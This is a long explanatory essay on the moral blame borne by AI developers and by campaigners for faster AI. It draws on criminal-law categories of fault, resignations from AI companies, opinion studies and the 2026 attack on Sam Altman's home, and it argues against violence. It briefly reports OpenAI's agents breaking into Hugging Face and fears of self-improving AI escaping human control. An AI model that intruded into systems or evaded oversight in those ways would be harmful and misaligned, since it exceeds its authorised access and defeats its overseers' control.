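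This episode is strong evidence against the first explanation, at least for researchers. One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". The Irish Times spoke to a dozen employees at several companies, who described encrypted chats and private dinners about the danger. One wouldn't expect these private conversations if the alarm were only for show. But people who go to such dinners are more worried than their colleagues, so the reports don't show how many of the companies' staff agree.

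It is harder to tell people who accept the gamble from people who fear their competitors. Altman's and Amodei's offers to slow down together fit the second group. Such offers commit them to little until somebody proposes a binding agreement, and the companies also worry that agreeing among themselves would break antitrust law. Whether they support a law that makes everyone stop will show more clearly which group they belong to.

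Money also matters, since Marks himself named it. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Newport doubts that money explains the most dangerous work, because he thinks both companies could abandon their unsupervised, hacking-capable agents with almost no loss of revenue. He guesses that their leaders follow a technological faith in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. However, Anthropic told prospective investors that each version of its model Claude helps build the next and that this may give the company a competitive edge, so it has a commercial motive for self-improvement at least.

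Marks's remark that senior people worry more counts against a simple version of self-deception, in which success makes people forget the danger. Anthropic's staff might instead see the danger clearly but fool themselves about their excuse for pushing ahead, by exaggerating how bad everyone else is. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

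### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics on the left think extinction warnings help the companies. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls them "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, the warnings attract investment because a machine that could end civilization must be extremely powerful. Seymour argues that the danger has become the justification for the work, because conscientious people tell themselves that someone evil will build the technology if they don't. He doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying.

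Seymour also thinks the theory behind the warnings is confused. In his view, a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, and people who fear its "goals" have mistaken a description of its behavior for a cause. But a system can do damage whether or not it has goals, as a faulty thermostat can by overheating a house, and as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

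A second theory is that the warnings are a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers guessing what the executives believe a waste of time. She writes that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing the harm their products already do, and that it came just as opposition to data centers was growing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a similar point in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), noting that armies already use AI systems to kill people.

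In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies, whose executives decided in December 1953 to respond to evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies achieve the same result by drawing attention to future dangers instead of present ones. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none of them kept to it. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction from AI, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

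The order of events doesn't show that the first caused the second. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the March 2023 letter, so the letter is weak evidence of an industry plan. The final AI Act also imposed duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done, and this would be an unexpected result of a campaign to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

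On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls all such theories "clearly false" and gives three reasons. The first is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as company staff. He cites Grace's latest survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. Hinton left Google to warn people, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Nobody has given company staff the same survey, so "just as worried" goes slightly too far, but independent experts are clearly worried enough that the companies can't have invented the fear.

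Alexander's second reason is that the executives said these things before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This is good evidence about Amodei, but weaker evidence about Altman and Musk, who soon co-founded OpenAI and used the danger to explain why the world needed it.

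Their later statements also fit badly with the marketing theory. The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024, found that Altman had played down extinction as OpenAI grew, saying in 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to die. Lovely also found that Musk was the only head of a top technology company who had clearly affirmed the danger, while Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had all dismissed it. If fear of extinction sold AI, these executives would have had a financial reason to encourage it.

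The third reason is that the plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events in 2026 support this. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who suspected some "PR and marketing", responded to Hubinger's post by pleading with investors not to put money into Anthropic. AI shares fell in the days after the warnings, Newport endorsed a call for a boycott, and nonprofits later quoted executives' words against them in court. But Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public that November, so the warnings can't have frightened investors very much.

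Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, mostly through social pressure, which they would be unlikely to do if such talk were advertising. Hubinger and Marks spoke out and kept their jobs, so the pressure has limits.

The theory that companies made up the danger to sell products is therefore almost certainly wrong. But people can sincerely believe something and still use it to their advantage. The Associated Press's report on ABC News describes companies that seized on Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders and to influence the rules they will have to follow. Anyone who considers themselves careful also has a strong interest in believing that only careful people can be trusted with superintelligence.

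### How far to trust people with a motive

Having a motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Some of the tobacco companies' opponents were lawyers hoping to get rich from lawsuits, but smoking did cause cancer. Anyone who can check an argument can ignore the motives of the person making it. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word, as outsiders must when Hubinger tells them that Anthropic has no plan.

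Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. If a company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger was serious and 60% of the time when it wasn't, hearing the warning should raise your estimate only to about 27%. Now suppose a researcher picked at random would resign in protest 5% of the time if the danger was serious and 1% of the time if it wasn't. That researcher's resignation should raise your estimate to about 56%. The resignation is better evidence because few people would give up a job in protest without a reason.

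Among thousands of researchers, though, somebody will resign in protest whether or not the danger is serious, and the public will hear about that person. The share of researchers who resign is therefore more informative than any single case, including Coxon's. A sacrifice also shows only that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be mistaken. What Coxon was able to see matters too. Fortune's headline implied that he had spent three years at one laboratory, but he was at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, and that his complaint was about where the race was leading.

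Hubinger's admission deserves more trust than most company statements because it hurt his employer. Courts reason similarly when they admit secondhand reports of statements people made against their own interests.

The same test applies to people on the other side. Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, argues that some well-informed people warn of extinction because they have incentives to do so. He has a point. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, Bengio's nonprofit depends on donors, and a dramatic resignation brings fame. But Ng invests in AI start-ups, and David Sacks, the presidential adviser who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down, is a venture capitalist. Nearly everyone who knows enough about AI to be worth hearing has some stake in it, so it makes sense to rely on their arguments where possible and to give extra weight to anything they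 say against their own interests.

### Four supporters and four kinds of fault

The Model Penal Code, the source of the earlier definition of recklessness, distinguishes four states of mind. People act intentionally if they are trying to bring about a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow. The two lesser faults are recklessness, which is consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Most people's moral judgments follow these legal categories fairly closely.

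A campaigner might sincerely put the total risk at 0.1%, which still means 8.3 million expected deaths. But if only people alive today count, she can believe that getting AI a year sooner would save far more lives than that, so she isn't consciously taking an unjustifiable risk. She might be negligent if her figure were absurd, but the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still gave 0.12% after two months of arguing with people who disagreed. She is at worst mistaken if she has looked into the question with similar care, but she has much less of an excuse if she chose the number because it suited her employer.

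The fitting accusation against an executive who puts the risk at 20% and builds anyway is recklessness. Negligence is too weak a charge because he accepts 1.66 billion expected deaths, but he isn't trying to kill anyone or practically certain that anyone will die. Whether the accusation holds depends on his justification. If his company's presence reduced the risk from 21% to 20%, he would be saving 83 million expected lives. He would need good evidence of that reduction, and nobody has measured whether careful companies make the outcome safer.

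Under the Code, people charged with recklessness also can't defend themselves by saying they chose the lesser evil if they were reckless in creating the situation that forced the choice. An executive who helped start the AI race would have a harder time using this defense than someone who joined later, when several companies were already racing.

A third supporter never thinks about the question. The mathematician William Clifford described a man like this in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner suspects that his old ship needs repairs, but he talks himself out of his doubts by recalling that it has survived many voyages. He watches "with a light heart" as it leaves with emigrants aboard, and he collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought him guilty of their deaths although his belief was sincere, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thought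 he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Bengio accuses himself of something close to this. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He could no longer tell himself this after ChatGPT was released.

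American courts treat some people who avoid the truth as if they knew it. Under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, this applies only to people who believe something is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An engineer who refuses to open a safety report because he suspects what is in it might qualify. An engineer who is too interested in his work to ask about the risks is negligent, which is a lesser fault but still a real one when eight billion lives may be at stake.

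The fourth supporter is a successionist, who would accept AI replacing humanity. Lovely reports in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that Larry Page has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "sentimental nonsense". Such a person may be fully informed, so factual ignorance is no excuse. How much they are at fault depends on their aim. If they would count the project as a failure unless humans died, they intend the deaths. If they want AI to flourish and don't mind what happens to people, they are knowing or reckless, depending on how likely they think the deaths are. If they expect people to let AI replace them willingly over many generations, they may have no plan to harm anyone, but they could still be negligent in assuming it would happen that way.

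Philosophers disagree about whether a sincere but terrible moral belief excuses the person who acts on it. Gideon Rosen argues that people who do wrong because of a moral mistake aren't to blame unless they are to blame for the mistake. Elizabeth Harman replies that failing to care about what matters is blameworthy. On her view, sincerity does not reduce the guilt of a successionist who thinks that eight billion deaths would be fine.

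Mistakes about facts excuse people more easily. A nurse who gives a patient poison from a bottle that a pharmacist labeled as medicine has done nothing wrong. She would have done wrong if the bottle had smelled strange and she hadn't checked it. How much people should check depends on how much harm they could do and how easily they could find out. A chatbot subscriber contributes almost nothing and may reasonably leave the matter to others. A lobbyist trying to defeat a safety law should at least know the best arguments for it. A senior researcher can read internal test results that the public never sees, and so can hardly plead ignorance.

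Critics have the same duty, because if they are wrong about the danger, they could delay treatments that would have saved millions of people. Someone who campaigns for a moratorium without ever considering the harm it could do is at fault in the same way as the shipowner.

### Staying, leaving and complicity

People can share the blame for something they oppose. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin suggest that a person's complicity depends partly on how much their contribution matters, what they know, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Safety researchers at AI companies know a great deal and mostly don't share the purpose of winning the AI race. It is much less clear how much their contribution matters, because some safety work also makes products easier to sell.

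In a letter of October 2026 addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", Bengio urged those who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. In November he told CBS News that staff who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. By then Anthropic's share sale had made many of them millionaires, which removes some of the financial pressure to stay but makes it harder to believe that the money hasn't influenced them.

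Scott Alexander disagrees with this strategy, which he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, Alexander argues, survival may depend on whether the companies that build superintelligence employ people who take alignment seriously, and mass resignations would remove those people. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue, and that resignations obviously work as warnings.

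Coxon's resignation certainly worked as a warning, since Amodei's essay appeared four days later. Later resignations may attract less attention as they become familiar. Mowshowitz's other example is Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Coxon and O'Callahan were both doing work that makes AI more capable, so their departures did not directly set back safety research. Alexander's argument gives people in such jobs little reason to stay, but it is much stronger for someone whose job is to find out whether a model is lying.

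When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a charitable foundation for Anthropic in November 2025, he published his reasons. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that nobody had an adequate plan. He joined anyway to help shape Claude's character, because he expected to do more good there than outside.

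Carlsmith can't claim that he didn't know, so his defense depends entirely on whether he is right about the good he can do. His openness counts in his favor because it lets outsiders hold him to his reasons and makes it harder for Anthropic to use his presence as proof that everything is fine. But a company can benefit from employing someone so thoughtful even if it ignores his advice, and he is poorly placed to judge whether that is happening.

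On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement attacking the company's reputation for caution. Titled "MisAnthropic", it declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development.

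Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* sets out grounds for doubting Anthropic's commitment to safety. In February 2026 the company removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Its investor filing described Claude's role in building later versions of Claude as a "virtuous cycle". The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight.

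The first two grounds are publicly documented and fairly damaging. A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do matters most when competition is fierce, which is when Anthropic dropped it. The lobbying allegation is harder to assess, since a company can support regulation in general and have honest objections to a particular bill. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement concerns the company's conduct and isn't a technical test of its models. The statement therefore doesn't establish that Claude is more dangerous than other companies' models. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

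Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Twelve days later, Amodei announced the company's six-week training delay, but said no incident had prompted it. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will still give up time for safety, though the old commitment required much more.

The people who have warned most openly about extinction are therefore the hardest to excuse on grounds of ignorance. Amodei, Hubinger and Carlsmith all put the risk at 10% or more, so they need a justification for what they do. Many who campaign for faster AI have a better excuse because they sincerely think the danger is tiny. If they have examined the best arguments against their view, they don't deserve the blame that most listeners hear in "People who campaign for faster AI development are helping humanity destroy itself", even if the sentence turns out to be true. The blame is fairer for those who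 call the danger a hoax without having looked into it, and fairest for those who believe in the danger, have no good reason to think that speed will reduce it, and campaign for speed anyway.

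## What the language of suicide and murder does to the debate

"Suicide" and "murder" are about the strongest words critics can use to blame supporters of AI development. Critics who use them make claims about the accused that they wouldn't make by saying "dangerous" or "reckless".

People usually assume that someone about to jump off a bridge isn't thinking clearly, so they hold on to him and find a doctor instead of debating with him. Calling a policy "self-harm" extends that assumption to everyone who favors it. The critic can then treat any reasons a supporter gives as further symptoms. But supporters mostly disagree with critics about probabilities, or about how much a longer life is worth, and they may be badly mistaken about both without being ill.

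In ordinary speech, "murder" implies an intention to kill, and hardly any supporter of AI wants anybody dead. A critic could point out that the Model Penal Code also counts a killing as murder if it is reckless enough to show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". But the critic would have to show that the developer had caused a death and had no serious justification. Today, a critic could at most accuse an AI executive of recklessly endangering people.

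Supporters of AI development use the same kind of language. "The doomers will doom us" reverses the example sentence by saying that caution will kill us, and "doomer" is also a diagnosis because it makes a forecast sound like a gloomy temperament. Marc Andreessen, who calls failing to prevent deaths with AI a form of murder, also wrote of an "apocalypse cult", according to The AI Daily Brief. Calling a group a cult suggests that its members need rescuing, rather than an answer to their arguments. His charge of murder is no better supported than the critics', since people who delay a medicine don't want the patients to die.

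### Shame as a tactic

Some critics use harsh moral language on purpose. They argue that people direct moral judgments at other people, not at "incentives" or "race dynamics". A mother who learned that a neighbor was endangering her children would denounce him, and she would doubt anyone who warned her of the danger and then went to his barbecue. On this view, critics who warn that AI might kill everyone but stay friendly with its builders sound insincere.

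Shame has changed some industries. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped to make antipersonnel mines, and 17 of them promised to stop. Making mine parts was a minor business for most of them, but an AI company would be giving up its main product. Shame might work better on recruits. The leading companies depend on a fairly small number of researchers, who could earn a good living elsewhere and care what their friends think of them.

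But critics also need those researchers. Much of the best evidence about what developers privately believe came from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, who all worked at the companies. Insiders who expect strangers to call them murderers have less reason to talk to them and more reason to spend time with colleagues who approve of the work. Advocates of stigma reply that a decade of friendly conversation did not slow AI down, which is true but doesn't show that stigma would have worked better.

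Stigmatizing someone also requires more certainty than anyone has. A critic can easily change her mind after calling a product launch premature, but if she wrongly called a former colleague evil and persuaded others to shun him, she has done him real harm. She can avoid most of this risk by condemning the work rather than his character. Telling an engineer that his project could kill people and that he should leave it also gives him something to do, which calling him evil doesn't.

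### What extinction warnings do to opinion

Critics often complain that extinction warnings make people forget the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content.

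Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter. The extinction headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| What participants rated | First test | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (weak evidence) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (weak evidence) | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
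| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

Only the result in the first row is reliable, and an increase of 0.28 is just 7% of the scale's length. The −0.42 is the only result that fits the complaint about distraction, and it disappeared in the larger repeat. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few effects of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

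The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't stop individuals from worrying about present harms. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every danger highly, but a regulator with 20 inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, also notes that effects on funding and regulators' attention remain an open question.

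Warnings about extinction may still be a poor way to start a movement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They explain that reminders of death make people defensive, that most people underestimate exponential growth, and that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They want campaigners to build support for regulation by talking about everyday harms, which is close to the strategy Soares considers dishonest.

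Their explanation can't be complete, because extinction warnings had a huge audience in September 2026, though being widely read is different from getting people to act. A compromise may be possible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August, in which liberals and conservatives recorded their reactions to messages about AI. The argument for safety rules that worked with both groups, and with men and women, began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and then to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, so this finding is more useful as a hint to campaigners than as a measure of public opinion.

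The bluntest message can persuade people who come to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the attendees at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered the same questions again afterwards, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how a less interested crowd would have reacted. We also can't tell whether the change lasted.

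All these studies concern warnings rather than accusations. To find out what the word "murderer" adds, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people the same facts about AI with and without a moral condemnation of the people who build it. They would also have to include AI company employees, since the case for stigma depends largely on how employees respond. Without such evidence, the claims that shame would work on AI companies and that it would backfire are both guesses based on other industries.

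### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The dispute over language became much angrier in April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. The top of a driveway gate caught fire. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

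He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

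Months earlier, Moreno-Gama had told the producers of a podcast about AI that he had considered "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a health insurance executive. But in a recorded interview he said of such violence, "it's not practical. It's not worth it."

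AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges over the firebomb. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been having a mental health crisis and had no desire to harm anyone. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* quotes her calling the case a "property crime, at best" and accusing prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man to win a billionaire's support. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it a "targeted attack" and said she would do the same for any other resident of the city.

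In July, Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now getting treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The document makes it harder to believe that he meant no harm, but it doesn't refute her account, because people with psychosis can make plans.

### Who was to blame?

Some of the industry's allies blamed the critics within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI "out of control". Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) quotes him as adding that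 it "always had the potential to cause violence". The AI Daily Brief reports that when leaders of the movement condemned the attack, Ball compared their statements to the disclaimer "this is not financial advice".

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, was a little more careful. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. Wolfe allowed that a few bad actors might have encouraged the violence, but he thought it was bad to lump all critics together as "doomers" and suggest that they shouldn't express their concerns. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe softened his criticism, saying Lehane had accepted that there were legitimate reasons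 to have questions.

The suspect's connections were disputed. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan calls him a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI says he had only joined its public online forum, where he posted 34 messages in about two years. According to the group, none explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI, a separate group, said Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when moderators said yes.

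Both groups condemned the attack. Stop AI also said it had removed its co-founders the year before for "provocative statements regarding violence". So Ball was right that some people in the movement had gone too far, but the removals suggest that Stop AI's condemnation was more than a disclaimer.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, condemned violence without exception in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He also asked critics to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop suggesting that AI companies had brought the attack on themselves. He thinks the risks of such language outweigh its benefits. He asked both sides to believe each other, saying that everyone he knows of who claims to fear extinction really does, and that most people who say they aren't worried are telling the truth.

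Robert Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026) separates two questions that Krishnan and Lehane treated as one. Wright argues that speakers aren't morally responsible for violence they neither advocated nor meant to encourage, but that it is still fair to ask whether their words made violence more likely. Their words might have, since a message that reaches millions of people will reach some who are psychotic, and the suspect's writings were plainly about extinction.

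But the same reasoning applies to much more than the critics' rhetoric. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, points out that some of the most alarming warnings have come from AI executives. Altman told a Senate hearing that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Wright suspects that anger at the industry's political influence mattered as much as Yudkowsky's arguments. He notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given $50 million to a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Wright is guessing about the mind of a man he has never met, but Krishnan's explanation is also a guess. People can also turn to violence over AI without believing that it will cause extinction. Four days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data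 center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

### Must a believer favor violence?

A more serious challenge to the critics is that violence follows from what they believe. The AI Daily Brief summarizes an essay by Jordan Shatal that asks what moral framework would allow people who think everyone is about to die to do no more than write op-eds. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

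1. AI developers will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops them.
2. People may use deadly force to stop others from killing.
3. Attacking developers would make the catastrophe less likely.
4. Nothing milder would work.

The argument has some force. Most people admire the German officers who tried to assassinate Hitler in 1944, and the law allows a bystander to kill an attacker if that is the only way to save the victim. Someone who accepted all four premises would have trouble explaining why they hadn't acted.

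Many critics don't accept the first premise. They put the risk at 10% or 20%, which is high enough to call AI development reckless but means that any given developer will probably kill nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something like that premise, so for them the argument has to fail at a later step.

The second premise is too broad. The right to defend others covers an attack that is happening now, when there is no time to call the police, but not an engineer whose work might contribute to a disaster years from now. If private conviction were enough, supporters who believe that delay causes millions of deaths would be equally entitled to attack people who campaign for a pause. Yet nobody thinks Andreessen must therefore favor such attacks. Critics have a further reason to reject the premise, since they object to a few people deciding on everyone's behalf to take a deadly risk, as a vigilante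 does.

The third premise fails because AI companies can replace their executives and have competitors. Suppose, generously, that an attack set AI back by two and a half days, about as much as Anthropic's six-week training delay did. If the attack also reduced by even one percentage point the chance of a law that would delay superintelligence by a year, the expected loss of delay would be over three and a half days, so on average the attack would bring superintelligence closer.

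Not everyone agrees that violence hurts a cause. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. But they can also reduce its support. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests in the United States in the 1960s pushed white voters toward the Republicans and probably decided the 1968 election, whereas nonviolent protests helped the Democrats. Riots are different from assassinations, so neither finding settles the question. A movement that wants a treaty between governments that distrust each other has particular reason to avoid looking dangerous.

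On the fourth premise, critics have milder options, and some are working. Polls show support for regulation, AI was an issue in the midterms, and nonprofits are suing the companies. Any ban would depend on police and courts, as every law does, and Mowshowitz makes an exception for that kind of force. Wanting the state to enforce a law after a public debate is very different from wanting to burn down someone's house.

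Belief in the danger therefore doesn't commit anyone to violence. But the order in which critics give their reasons against violence may matter. Mowshowitz defends people who stress that violence won't work, on the grounds that everyone already knows it is wrong. Moreno-Gama had said violence wasn't practical, and by the prosecutors' account he went ahead anyway. A practical objection fails once someone decides that violence would work, so critics should also say that it would be wrong even then. The word "murderer" weakens that moral objection, because most people think it is right to use force against a murderer. "Reckless" does much less to suggest that force is justified, and it is closer to what the evidence supports.

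The same care would change most of "People who campaign for faster AI development are helping humanity destroy itself". A defensible version would name the kind of AI and the kind of campaign, and drop "humanity destroy itself". It would also replace "are helping" with "may be", since the campaign could fail and the law it opposes might not have worked. A critic who also thinks that the benefits aren't worth the risk, or that the campaigners know about the risk, can argue for that separately. The revised sentence is much less memorable, but its author could defend every word: "People who campaign against safety laws for the most advanced AI may be raising the risk that it kills or permanently disempowers humanity, which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put at 10% or higher."
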